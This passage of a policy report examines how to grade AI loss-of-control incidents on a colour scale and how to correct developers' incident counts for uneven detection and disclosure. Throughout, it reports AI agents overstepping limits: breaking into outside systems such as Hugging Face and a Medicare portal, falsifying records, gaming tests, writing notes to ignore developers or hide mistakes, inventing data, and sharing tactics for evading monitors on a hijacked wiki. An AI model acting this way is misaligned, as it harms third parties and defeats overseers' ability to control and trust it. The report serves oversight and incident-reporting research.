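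An assessor also has to decide whether "reversible" refers to the loss of control or to its effects. OpenAI regained control of its agents, but it cannot undo the copying of Hugging Face's private data.

### Yellow, orange or red

The argument for yellow starts from the artificial conditions of the incident. OpenAI had deliberately removed protections that its customers' agents have. In a later test, it found that agents running with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software were more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) concludes that the guardrails in its products would have detected the incident as unsafe. Hannes Cools, a social scientist quoted in The Korea Times' *What to know about AI hacking blamed on rogue OpenAI models* (2026), objects to calling the agents rogue, because humans had chosen to switch off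 the safeguards. On this view, the field has alarming research findings and a few minor incidents in ordinary use, which matches the description of yellow.

Cools is right about who was responsible, but the scale grades what systems do, not who is to blame. A yellow rating also does not account for the combination of behaviours. Orange applies when two indicators occur together in the same context, and the Hugging Face agents both obtained unauthorised access and coordinated to get round human control.

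The trend also supports orange. In May an agent left a note asking others for a missing file, and by July more than a thousand agents were using a message board and dividing up the work. OpenAI found that severe forms of unauthorised communication became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. Similar behaviour appeared elsewhere. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) mentions a separate OpenAI model that escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub, and Anthropic's agents also entered outside systems. OpenAI regained control, so the incident also passes Verma's test for orange.

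Someone arguing for red can point to the scale's text, because the agents operated autonomously outside their limits, undermined safety mechanisms and caused measurable harm. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a cybersecurity researcher at Georgetown University, told The Korea Times that the attack showed the highest level of autonomy yet seen from a language model in a cyber operation. The agents also falsified records and remained active for two weeks after OpenAI's security staff first responded to the damage.

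Red best fits the published criteria, although orange is closer to their stated intent. An assessor who has to follow the text should choose red and publish the disagreement. Yellow is hard to defend for the field as a whole after July, though it is a fair grade for the visa case alone.

More evidence could settle some of this.

| Choice | Evidence that would help decide |
|---|---|
| Yellow or orange | How often agents do the same things in ordinary use with safeguards on, at more than one developer, and whether the cases have separate causes |
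| Orange or red, on reversibility | Whether OpenAI could have stopped the agents as soon as it tried, and whether they left any working access behind |
| Orange or red, on concealment | Whether any agent hid its actions from people, and whether subtler falsified records exist |

The outside investigation can't confirm that the situation was reversible, because its agreed scope left out how well the safeguards worked, how far the security compromise went and whether OpenAI's repairs were effective. OpenAI had outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, for its own investigation, but readers depend on OpenAI's account of the result.

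Even the findings on concealment call for some caution. The investigators had too much material to read themselves and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to analyse it. They noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident they would have caught one, and they worried that it described the agents too charitably.

### Apollo's degrees grade the outcome

Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, avoids many of these problems by grading results instead of behaviour. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) plotted 12 scenarios from the research literature by severity (how many people an event affects and how badly) and persistence (how difficult it is to interrupt the harm), using economic impact as a rough measure for both. They then divided loss of control into three degrees.

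| Degree | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm or inconvenience, relatively easy to contain, and below the economic threshold that US agencies use for a national-level event |
| Bounded loss of control | Great damage or suffering that people can contain, but with difficulty and perhaps at great cost |
| Strict loss of control | Maximally severe and permanent harm, such as human extinction |

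Both incidents are deviations. The visa applications caused almost no harm, and nothing known about the Hugging Face attack suggests damage on a national scale. Stix and colleagues say that their boundaries are not exact, but two assessors would probably agree on these cases within minutes. The classification does not depend on whether the test counted as production or whether the agents meant to deceive a human.

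The drawback is that the scale gives the same grade to 20 discarded forms and a break-in by 700 coordinated agents. If next year's agents attacked a hundred companies and each one recovered quickly, the grade might not change. A scale like this helps decide which events count as "loss of control". Stix and colleagues want to prevent false alarms over events that fall short of it, and calling the Hugging Face attack "red" on a loss-of-control scale is arguably one. But like any count of harms, an outcome scale gives little warning of a disaster.

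The two schemes are more compatible than they look, because persistence is close to the reversibility that Verma describes and the Institute's criteria leave out. Adding persistence to those criteria would let assessors distinguish a dangerous act that an operator stopped at once from one that continued after the operator had noticed it.

### A wording that two assessors could share

A more precise version could classify incidents by whether an action had effects outside the test environment, rather than by whether it occurred in research or production. It would count separate underlying faults from the past 12 months, and only those confirmed by original records or the affected organisation. Below, an "outside effect" means that an agent acted without authorisation, either on a system or person outside its operator's organisation or during ordinary use. The numbers are examples.

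| Level | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| White | Nobody has confirmed any of the seven indicators |
| Green | Confirmed indicators exist, but none had an outside effect |
| Yellow | One or two faults led to outside effects |
| Orange | Three or more faults led to outside effects, at two or more developers |
| Red | In a single case, an agent got past a safeguard, an outside organisation lost data, money or service, **and** unauthorised access continued or resumed more than 24 hours after the operator first recorded it |
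| Black | Seven days after identifying the agents responsible, the operator still cannot stop them, **and** outside organisations are still suffering losses |

Assessors would apply the highest level whose conditions are all met. The visa case alone is yellow. Adding the Hugging Face attack and the faulty connection behind Anthropic's break-ins brings the total to three faults at two developers, which meets the conditions for orange.

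The Hugging Face attack then raises the level to red, because OpenAI staff had seen unauthorised internet access in late May and agents regained it in July. The level is also red if the 24 hours start on 5 July, when the security team opened its incident. It stays at orange only if they start with the alert on 19 July, so the wording has to specify when the 24 hours begin. Anthropic's break-ins would not be red, because it stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on the day it began its review and found the first suspicious transcripts.

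This precision has drawbacks. Because red no longer mentions concealment, an agent that falsified its logs for months inside a sealed test would remain green. The Institute's scale would at least let an assessor treat the falsification as an alarming sign. An operator could also make the timing start later by failing to record what its staff had seen. And a fixed limit of three faults will become too easy to reach as developers run more agents.

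The most serious drawback of precise criteria is that they can miss slow changes. The Institute's working group expects that loss of control may well emerge gradually, as AI systems gain influence over economic and social decisions without any dramatic break-in. This could happen even if no single event met the conditions for orange or red. Vague criteria let an experienced assessor raise the level anyway, based on a pattern that nobody had defined. Allowing assessors to overrule the written result would keep that option, but two assessors would then disagree about when to use it.

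## Comparing developers that disclose differently

Suppose two developers each ran agents for ten million hours last quarter and used the same definition of an incident. Developer A's agents caused 20 incidents. Its staff noticed 80% of them, and the company published 75% of the incidents they noticed. Developer B's agents caused 60 incidents, but its staff noticed only 25%, and the company published 20% of those.

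| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents that happened | 20 | 60 |
| Incidents that staff noticed | 16 | 15 |
| Incidents that the company published | 12 | 3 |

Judging by the published figures, B is four times as safe as A. In fact, B's agents broke their limits three times as often.

The same problem distorts the level for the whole field. Together, the two developers published 15 of their 80 incidents. If B began to search and publish the way A does, B would publish 36 and the total would rise to 48, even though the agents' behavior hadn't changed. If A copied B instead, A would publish one incident and the total would fall to four.

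Anyone who knew the percentages could correct the counts by division. The estimates would be 12 / (0.8 × 0.75) = 20 incidents for A and 3 / (0.25 × 0.2) = 60 for B. The correction is much less reliable for B, because each published incident represents 20 real ones. One extra published incident would raise B's estimate from 60 to 80, but A's only from 20 to about 22. For real developers, outsiders don't know the percentages.

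### OpenAI's reporting framework

OpenAI's framework of 16 September 2026 covers the process from noticing an incident to publishing it. The company described its earlier disclosures as ad hoc. According to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, OpenAI had often waited to report several cases together, or had added them to the documents it publishes with new models.

Any OpenAI employee can now flag a suspected case of misalignment, meaning behaviour that goes against what the model's developers or users intended. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, safety and alignment teams then assess what happened, what is still unknown and whether it affected anyone outside the company. They assign the case to one of three tracks. If they decide against publishing, an employee who disagrees can appeal to senior leadership, according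 to Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents*.

| Track | Type of case | Target for publication |
|---|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | OpenAI can report it with little further work | 6 business days |
| Minor investigation | It needs more technical review | 12 business days |
| Larger investigation | It is complex, and usually involves a third party | None |

The cases that matter most to outsiders therefore have no deadline. The Korea Times reports that OpenAI said the Hugging Face incident would have gone on the track for larger investigations. The company may publish an initial notice before finishing such an investigation, but says security and legal obligations can delay the details.

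OpenAI prioritizes new mechanisms, meaning ways of misbehaving that it has not reported before. This makes sense for researchers, who learn more from a new kind of failure than from another example of a known one. But it is a problem for setting a status level, because a known failure could become ten times as common without producing a new report.

OpenAI published six reports with the framework. Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI* gives dates and figures for several of them.

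| What the models did | Dates or figures |
|---|---|
| An unreleased model added instructions to its own working summaries, including one to ignore the developer's messages | 27 summaries; it happened on 18 July and OpenAI found it on 9 August |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, during training, wrote summaries that told its later self to hide mistakes | 2.15% of monitored summaries |
| A model used an access key that someone had accidentally exposed on GitHub, failed to get the earnings data it wanted and made up the figures | It happened on 15 May and OpenAI found it ten days later |
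| Models uploaded files to public websites to get a citation or search for an image, without asking the user | October 2025 and January 2026 |
| Models in separate training runs exchanged answers through an internal software store | No total given |
| Agents working together shared a workbook through a public website, despite instructions to use only local files | April 2026 |

OpenAI correctly warns that these reports do not show how often misalignment occurs. In the table, one report covers 27 summaries and another covers two separate uploads, so "six" is the number of documents, not incidents. OpenAI also chose which cases to write up.

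The GPT-5.6 Sol report does contain a rate, however. OpenAI detected the same behaviour in 0.27% of monitored summaries during the training of GPT-6 Astra, about an eighth of the rate for Sol. If the monitor and the training tasks were similar, this is better evidence of a change than any number of separate reports. Comparing two models from one company also avoids most of the problems of comparing companies.

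The dates also help explain changes in the number of reports. OpenAI published the access-key case 114 days after finding it. If the company publishes future cases of that kind within 12 business days, the number of reports will rise in the first few quarters because it is publishing faster.

### What other developers publish

OpenAI said in September that no industry-wide standard existed for disclosing misalignment, so other developers' reports differ in what they cover and when they appear. Anthropic has published detailed accounts of its incidents and the number of transcripts it searched. It also describes bad behaviour in its system cards, which supplied most of the public cases in METR's log of agent incidents. Anthropic's large share of these cases is more likely to reflect fuller disclosure than worse behaviour by its agents, so ranking developers by the log would be misleading.

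Google and Meta have also disclosed cases in which their agents reached outside systems, according to a Reuters report cited in JawaPos' *Albanese Ungkap Agen AI OpenAI Akses Portal Medicare Australia Tanpa Izin* (2026). The Ukrainian site bzh.life, in *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, reports that Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test in May 2026. The site calls this the first known case of its kind, although Anthropic dates one of its own to January. The order in which incidents become public can easily mislead readers about which developer had one first.

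The Indian Express reports that Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot AI, the only Chinese company it names, all disclosed incidents months after they happened. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) reports that China has required AI services to report illegal content to the government since 2023. That duty applies to what a service produces and would not obviously cover an agent that escapes from a test.

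None of these accounts mentions xAI. Its agents may have stayed within their limits, its staff may not have looked for incidents, or the company may have found some and kept them private. Rating xAI green on this evidence would mean assuming the most favorable explanation without grounds.

| Developer | Incident disclosures in 2026 | What a fair comparison would still need |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Six reports, a published procedure and a long account of the Hugging Face breach | Total agent-hours, and the share of violations its monitors catch |
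| Anthropic | Incident reports with the size of each search, and examples in system cards | The same, plus a regular schedule |
| Google and Meta | Cases of agents reaching outside systems | How much they searched, and what they left out |
| Moonshot AI | At least one late disclosure | Almost everything |
| xAI | None named in these accounts | Almost everything |

### The German wiki

In the spring of 2026, OpenAI's agents took over DseWiki, a German-language website for programmers that anyone can edit. The site had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), and the agents added thousands. They used it as a message board for tips on cheating in tests and hiding from human monitors. When a moderator began deleting their pages in June, an agent posted the address of a backup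 page, as Nairametrics' *OpenAI agents hijack German website, share tactics to evade detection* (2026) describes.

Fortune (2026) reports that these agents had permission to use the web, so they did not have to escape first. An indicator that tracked only escapes from sealed test environments would have missed them.

The public learned of the episode from outside researchers. A group called Nightingale found the pages in late August and published its findings on 4 September, and Reuters reported the same day that OpenAI officials had known for weeks. OpenAI confirmed the episode the next day. It later said it had not disclosed the episode because the activity was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*.

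The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* accepts that the distinction is real, since the Hugging Face break-in harmed a third party and the wiki activity looked to OpenAI like a research finding. But the distinction determined whether the public heard about the wiki episode. Thousands of unauthorised edits to someone else's website would count as a broken limit under the common list suggested earlier, whichever department handled them.

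Reuters' sources said OpenAI had known for weeks, but Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident* that the company knew before the Hugging Face break-in, which would make the delay about two months or more. Part of the evidence is that visitors from OpenAI addresses had looked at the wiki just before the agents stopped. Both accounts could be true if a few engineers knew in early July and executives found out in August. A scheme that measures delay should therefore count from the first record any employee made.

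According to Engadget's *Rogue OpenAI agents took over a German coding forum*, Reuters reported that some OpenAI employees wanted to investigate closely and met resistance, including from legal advisers. OpenAI denies that its legal team discouraged an investigation.

Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that the European Commission confirmed it had received an incident report about the wiki from OpenAI but would not say when. The regulator may therefore have known while the public did not. The probability that a developer discloses an incident can differ between regulators and the public, so a developer that tells regulators everything can still appear to have had no incidents to anyone who relies on its website.

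Volunteers kept searching, and by 10 September they had found likely agent activity on at least 14 websites, including a wiki for a high-school chemistry class, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Most of the finds were small, and the volunteers could not link most of the new sites to any company. An incident record needs an "unknown developer" category for such cases. Otherwise, assessors have to leave them out or attribute them to whichever company is already in the news.

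Public databases do not necessarily correct the record. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026), an entry in its incident monitor with an AI-generated summary, dates the start of the episode to May 2023, three years too early. A chart of incidents by starting date would therefore put it in the wrong place.

### Eighty-four days to an email

On 18 June 2026 an internal OpenAI model was researching public spending on medicine. A statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, repeatedly blocked its requests. The model bypassed the blocks, read non-public files and wrote a file to the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed patients' records.

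The Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026) and the government emails described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) together show how the news passed from the developer to the public.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June (19 June in Australia) | The model enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident | 55 |
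| 10 September | OpenAI emails a mailbox for security tips from the public | 84 |
| 11 September | Staff at Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, see the email | 85 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness and tells Australia's cybersecurity centre | 89 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the incident | 93 |
| 24 September | The prime minister announces it | 98 |

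For up to 55 of the 84 days, OpenAI had not noticed the incident, which it found only by going back through billions of training and test runs. It then knew about the incident for at least 29 days without telling the agency. Better monitoring would shorten the first period but not the second, which only a different notification policy would shorten.

OpenAI's new framework might not have helped. A deadline of 12 business days from 12 August would have fallen on 28 August, but a case affecting a foreign government would probably have gone on the track without a deadline. For comparison, OpenAI notified Hugging Face within about two days of detecting its agents' activity. Hugging Face had already announced an intrusion by then, which may have made a quick notification easier to justify. The delay therefore varies even for a single developer, so assessors cannot apply one fixed correction.

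The Australian government also took time. The email sat in the mailbox for more than a day, and nine days passed before it reached the prime minister's office. A scheme that counts incidents by publication date would attribute all 98 days to the developer.

Outsiders went public first in several of the year's best-known cases. Hugging Face announced its own break-in, researchers exposed the wiki and the prime minister announced the Medicare access. According to The Business Times, OpenAI also acknowledged an intrusion into RubyGems, a store of software packages, only after third parties had reported it. Outsiders can discover an incident most easily when an agent leaves public traces or a victim is willing to speak. When an agent misbehaves on its developer's own servers, there are no public traces and no outside victim to speak up, so these cases are a poor guide to the incidents that are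 still unpublished.

### Why silence pays

A company that publishes an incident faces scrutiny and legal risk that a competitor avoids by staying silent. Journalists write about the incident, legislators ask questions, and lawyers can subpoena the records behind the report. A company that never searched its transcripts has no such records to hand over. California sued OpenAI over Hugging Face, and the White House described Anthropic's web forms as fraudulent after Anthropic disclosed them.

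Answering questions can also harm a developer. After the Hugging Face incident, two members of Congress asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases. One of them said the company refused to answer, Nolan reports. When the wiki story broke, that member promised hearings if his party won the House of Representatives.

Companies also have reasons to disclose. Employees or victims may reveal an incident anyway, and press coverage will then include the concealment as well as what the agent did. A company that publishes early has some influence over the technical account, and customers and regulators may trust it more. These reasons are strongest when a company expects someone else to find out, so they are least likely to prompt disclosure of incidents that only its own staff could discover.

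Ordinary financial regulation has not solved the problem. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared AI incidents with the filings companies must make to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. These filings must describe risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, and companies can be liable for misleading statements. Of 1,901 incidents with filings from both periods, half involved a type of risk that the company did not disclose before or after the incident. The companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents.

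The filings disclosed the type of risk behind 67% of system failures, such as errors and security weaknesses, but only 2% of harms to society at large, such as damage to the news media. Allmendinger and colleagues conclude that the filings record risks to the company more than harm to other people.

The 2% differs from the disclosure probability in the worked example because the incidents came from public databases built largely on news reports, so the sample leaves out incidents that only the companies noticed. The figure does show that outsiders supply nearly all the entries in the public record.

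### When more reports are good news

In hospitals, a high number of reported errors can be a good sign. In the 1990s the researcher Amy Edmondson compared medication errors in several units and found that the best-led teams had more recorded errors, although she had expected them to have the fewest. A colleague who had not seen the error figures observed the units and found that staff in some of them discussed mistakes openly, while staff in others feared punishment and kept quiet. The open units had more errors on record, at least partly because people were willing to report them.

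Aviation has gone further and estimated how complete its reports are. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that the Federal Aviation Administration's systems capture 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. At that level, reporting has little room to improve, so a rise in reports probably means more collisions or more flights. If the systems had captured only 45.5%, an improvement to 91% would have doubled the count without any increase in collisions.

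Most of the collision reports behind that coverage come from one central system, but at least ten others contribute. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added details to another 7%. In AI, the equivalent would be to collect reports from developers, their testing partners, the owners of affected websites and individual employees, and merge the duplicates.

Protecting people who report also matters. NASA has run a confidential reporting system for US aviation since 1976, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for accidental violations that people report promptly. NASA also warns users not to treat the number of voluntary reports as a measure of how often something happens. OpenAI gave a similar warning about its six reports.

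A developer that reports many incidents is not necessarily safe. Developer B would also publish more incidents if its agents became worse. More reports are reassuring only with separate evidence that detection improved, such as a new monitor or a wider search.

A legal duty to report does not by itself make companies' figures fair to compare. Since 2021, for example, the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving and driver-assistance systems. In the first data NHTSA released, in June 2022, Tesla accounted for 273 of the 392 crashes involving driver assistance. NHTSA warned that the data were not adjusted for the number of vehicles or the miles driven, and that companies differed in how they learned of crashes. Tesla's cars send data to the company automatically, while some other manufacturers relied more on customers' reports.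 Tesla may have had a safety problem, but its crash count could not establish that.

### What each remedy corrects

Shared definitions are the usual first proposal, and they are necessary. Mengesha and colleagues note that there is no agreed way to analyse AI incident data or compare it over time. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) includes a template for incident reports that records the AI model's version, its level of autonomy, the tools it could use, the safeguards in place, who was affected and what may have contributed. Such a template would make individual reports much easier to compare. If the reports are used to set a status level, it should also record when the incident happened, when someone first noticed it and how.

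But A and B already used the same definition, and the comparison still failed.

Dividing incident counts by exposure can make them look carefully measured, but it doesn't correct for differences in detection and disclosure. Suppose B had run its agents for 30 million hours and A for ten million. Both would actually have had two incidents per million hours, but the published rates would be 1.2 for A and 0.1 for B, making B look twelve times as safe.

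Mandatory reporting removes differences in disclosure if companies comply. A would then report 16 incidents and B 15, instead of 12 and 3. This is an improvement, but the two would look about equal even though B has three times as many incidents as A. B would also have a new reason not to improve its monitoring, because the law would require it to report whatever it found.

Many commentators on the wiki episode want compulsory disclosure. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, told Nolan that voluntary disclosure has its limits and that expanding current laws would be more durable. Mowshowitz argues that developers should not be allowed to decide whether such events become public. The episode supports their view, because a voluntary system let OpenAI define the episode as out of scope.

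*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) adds that reporting is a fairly small burden, because a company has to report only when an adverse event occurs and regulators can ask for less paperwork on minor ones. But a company can report only the events it notices, so A would fill in more forms than B despite having a third as many incidents. Regulators could offset this by requiring a minimum level of monitoring from every company.

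Mandates have produced empty disclosure before. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research on cybersecurity, where the risks companies disclosed once had some connection with later breaches. The connection weakened after official guidance in 2011 led companies to disclose such risks whatever their actual exposure. But they also cite a study in which injuries at US mines fell after operators had to include safety records in their financial filings. The operators had to publish specific records, which are harder to replace with standard wording.

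### Learning and punishment

Wei and Heim studied reporting systems in nine US industries, including aviation, nuclear power and healthcare, and described those systems along seven dimensions. The right-hand column below applies each dimension to a public status level.

| Dimension | Options | A choice that would suit a status level |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning from incidents, or holding someone accountable | Learning, with penalties handled elsewhere |
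| Who reports, and to whom | Users, victims, companies, employees, third parties or governments | Developers, employees and affected organisations, all to one body |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | Any unauthorised action by an agent, whatever the developer calls it |
| How far the risk developed | Hazards, situations, near misses or harm | Near misses and harm, counted separately |
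| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Mandatory for serious incidents, voluntary for the rest |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential for individuals; the body knows which developer is involved |
| What follows a report | Sharing information, public disclosure, audits or regulatory action | Published counts for each developer, with exposure and detection |

Wei and Heim found that incident reporting systems rarely serve both learning and accountability well. If pilots had to send voluntary reports straight to an agency that fines them, few would report. Wei and Heim suggest building a separate system for each goal. The Federal Aviation Administration has at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for different groups, such as pilots, technicians and flight attendants.

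A workable system for AI would have a compulsory channel for serious incidents and a confidential one for near misses and minor violations. The confidential channel would help a public indicator only if the body running it published totals or used them to set the indicator's level. California publishes one anonymised total of its confidential reports a year, too infrequently to keep a public indicator up to date.

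Protection should not cover everything, though. A developer should face consequences, even if it reports promptly, for letting an agent back onto the internet after its own staff have seen the agent break into a company. Otherwise developers could gain immunity just by reporting confidentially.

Companies already share some information privately. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. This can help one developer fix a weakness that another has found, but it gives outsiders no numbers. Others favour public institutions. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, argue for adverse-event reporting like that in healthcare and transport, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposes a common reporting framework and a safety board to investigate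 significant incidents.

### Auditing what a developer can see

The remaining problem is detection, and the most direct way to measure it is to plant violations. An outside evaluator could hide 40 realistic examples in each developer's transcripts without telling the monitoring staff. If A's staff caught 32 and B's caught 10, their estimated detection rates would be 80% and 25%. Dividing the number of real incidents each company noticed by its estimated detection rate gives an estimate of its true total.

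| Correction | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 3 |
| Each company must report everything it notices | 16 | 15 |
| Assessors also divide by the audited detection rate | 20 | 60 |

Forty planted examples give only a rough estimate. The 95% confidence interval for B's detection rate runs from about 14% to 40%, which puts its total number of incidents between about 37 and 106. A's total would be between about 18 and 25. These ranges are enough to show that B has more incidents, even though A published the higher count. They would be somewhat wider if they also allowed for chance in how many real incidents each company noticed.

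The result holds only if the planted examples are about as hard to spot as real ones. Evaluators should base the planted examples on past incidents, including ones that monitors missed, and change them regularly so that developers can't tune their monitors to the test.

The auditors must also be free to choose where to look, because even an honest report on an assigned week of transcripts can't show what happened in other weeks. In their report on the Hugging Face agents, Wijk and colleagues stated that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted. But OpenAI set the scope, and that limited what the report could cover. According to Nolan, the scope covered roughly the week of the breach and left out a separate compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure. Mowshowitz adds that OpenAI kept the wiki episode out of the investigation.

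David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that evaluators have to weigh how hard they press a company against the risk of losing access to it. A regulator could remove much of this pressure on evaluators by choosing the auditor and guaranteeing its access. To set a status level, the audit only has to establish how many planted violations the developer found, not explain every incident.

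### Estimating what two searches both missed

When nobody can plant violations, two separate searches for real ones can give an estimate of how many there are. Ecologists developed this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. They catch some fish, mark and release them, then catch another batch and count how many are marked.

Suppose a developer's staff search the transcripts from one quarter and find 40 incidents. An outside team searches the same transcripts without seeing the staff's results and finds 25, including 10 that the staff also found.

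1. The outside team found 10 of the staff's 40 incidents, or 25%.
2. If it found the same share of all incidents, its 25 finds are 25% of the total.
3. The total is therefore about 25 / 0.25 = 100.

In general,

estimated total = found by search 1 × found by search 2 / found by both

so here 40 × 25 / 10 = 100. The two searches found 55 different incidents between them (40 + 25 − 10), which leaves about 45 that both missed. Because the overlap is only 10, chance matters a good deal, and a standard 95% interval runs from about 60 to 130.

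The method assumes that at least one of the searches is equally likely to find every incident, and that being found by one search doesn't change an incident's chance of being found by the other. AI incidents will often break both assumptions, because any search is more likely to find a break-in at another company than a subtly falsified record.

Suppose there were actually 200 incidents, 50 conspicuous and 150 subtle. The staff find 30 conspicuous and 10 subtle ones, and the outside team finds 20 conspicuous and 5 subtle. The totals are still 40 and 25. But because both searches mostly found conspicuous incidents, the expected overlap is about 12, and the formula would give about 80, less than half the true number. The problem would be severe if both teams used the same AI model as a monitor, since they would both miss the incidents it fails to detect.

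The estimate can also be too high. If the staff search test transcripts and the outside team searches public websites, they may have only two incidents in common, and the formula would give 500. Poor matching would also raise the estimate, from 100 to 125 if assessors missed two of the ten shared incidents because the two teams described them differently.

The formula can easily give false comfort. Anthropic found three serious incidents in one review and four in a later one, including the same three. The formula gives an estimated total of 3 × 4 / 3 = 4, which would mean that none remained to be found. But Anthropic ran both searches and already knew about all four incidents when it ran the later one, and the numbers are tiny. Anthropic may have found every incident, or both searches may have missed the same ones.

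The wikis may be a better opportunity. OpenAI can search its own logs, and the volunteers search the public web, so their methods are very different. If OpenAI gave an independent evaluator its list of affected sites, the evaluator could compare it with the volunteers' list to estimate how many sites were affected. The estimate would cover only sites where agents left visible posts, and the evaluator would first have to exclude sites that other companies' agents had used. OpenAI would also have to compile its list without consulting the volunteers' findings.

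### "Not enough data" as a status

Assessors will often lack an audit, a second search and even a figure for exposure. In that case they should mark the developer grey, for "not enough data". Grey means that the evidence doesn't support any colour, so assessors should not treat it as a level between green and amber or average it with the colours.

A developer could get a colour once it publishes three things:

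- how many hours its agents ran, with separate figures for testing and ordinary use
- how much of that activity it monitored, and what share of planted violations the monitors caught
- every incident it noticed under the shared definition, with the dates of the event and its discovery

Under these rules, every developer in the earlier table would probably be grey today, including OpenAI and Anthropic. This may seem unfair to the companies that disclose the most, so the scheme can also show which of the three items each company has supplied. Readers could then distinguish a developer that has supplied two items from one that has supplied none.

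Developers must not be able to use grey to avoid a worse rating, whether by withholding data or by withdrawing it. If an affected organisation confirms a severe incident, the developer should get the level that the incident warrants, however little else it has published. If an amber developer stops reporting, assessors should keep the amber rating and mark it as out of date.

The level for the whole field should be shown with how much of the field it covers, for example "amber, based on two of six developers". Confirmed incidents at those two can justify raising the level even without data from the other four, but a green level needs evidence about all six.

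A developer that has had no incidents can still publish details of its searches for them. This answers the objection, which some companies may raise, that a grey rating punishes developers with nothing to disclose. If a developer's agents ran for three million hours, its monitors caught 80% of planted violations and its staff found no incidents, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3 / (0.8 × 3 million), or about 1.25 incidents per million hours. That result supports a green rating much better than an empty incident page does.

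## Deciding what a change of level leads to

The body that runs a public indicator should decide who does what at each level before it publishes the first reading. Once the level is amber, everyone can see who would lose money under each option, and agreement becomes much harder.

### What to settle before the first level

| Question | A possible answer |
|---|---|
| Who sets the level? | Seven assessors with fixed terms and no financial stake in any developer |
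| How often? | On a fixed date each quarter, and within three days of a confirmed severe incident |
| Who can override the written rules? | Any five of the seven, upwards or downwards, with published reasons. The override lapses after 30 days unless they renew it |
| How does the level come down? | The indicators meet the written conditions, and somebody outside the developer has tested any repair |
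| What if a review date passes without a decision? | The level stays where it is, and the assessors mark it as overdue |

The people who assess the level shouldn't be the ones who bear the consequences when it changes. A regulator that has to staff an investigation every time the level turns amber has a reason to keep it green, and so does a developer that would have to stop its tests.

Each level also needs a list of duties. A useful duty specifies who must do what, and by when. The duties below are invented examples.

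| Level rises to | Developers | Government | Other organisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amber | Search recent transcripts for the same fault within 7 days, and report the result even if they find nothing | Gives affected organisations a contact and technical help | Check their logs for the signs the assessors list |
| Red | Stop the type of run involved until an outside evaluator has tested the repair | Decides within 14 days whether other developers must stop too | Limit automated access to sensitive systems |

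The last column is easy to forget. A hospital can't stop a developer's training run, but it can check its logs.

### Nine years of yellow and orange

From March 2002 to April 2011, the United States had a five-colour scale for the risk of terrorism: green, blue, yellow, orange and red. The presidential directive that created it required federal agencies to plan protective measures for each colour. States, cities and companies could choose whether to do the same.

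The national level began at yellow and rose to orange five times by the end of 2003, but was never green, blue or red. Later changes applied only to particular places or industries, such as financial buildings in New York, New Jersey and Washington in 2004. The only red alert was in August 2006, for flights from the United Kingdom, after British police uncovered a plot to blow up airliners. Air travel then stayed at orange until the scheme ended more than four years later.

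The colour rarely moved, partly because the definitions were vague. Yellow meant a "significant" risk of attack and orange a "high" one, so nobody could show that the risk had fallen below significant. Officials also had a reason to leave the level alone, since anyone who lowered it shortly before an attack would have been blamed. Leaving it alone had no downside for them, but it was expensive for others. In March 2003, as the Iraq war began and the level was orange, the US Conference of Mayors estimated that cities were spending about $70 million a week on extra security.

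Because the scheme had no written criteria, outsiders also had no way to judge whether a proposed change of level was politically motivated. Tom Ridge, the first homeland security secretary, wrote in a 2009 memoir that cabinet colleagues had pressed for a higher level just before the 2004 presidential election. Ridge refused, and wondered whether their reason was security or politics. Other officials denied a political motive.

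The replacement, the National Terrorism Advisory System, has no permanent colour. It began with two kinds of alert, "elevated" for a credible threat and "imminent" for one that is also specific and about to happen. An alert describes the threat, advises people what to do and has an end date, so officials have to justify keeping it. But the criteria for issuing one were so strict that the department issued none in more than four years. In December 2015 it added a milder "bulletin" for general trends, and from January 2021 to November 2023 it issued bulletins almost continuously. An end date makes each renewal visible, but officials can still renew out of caution.

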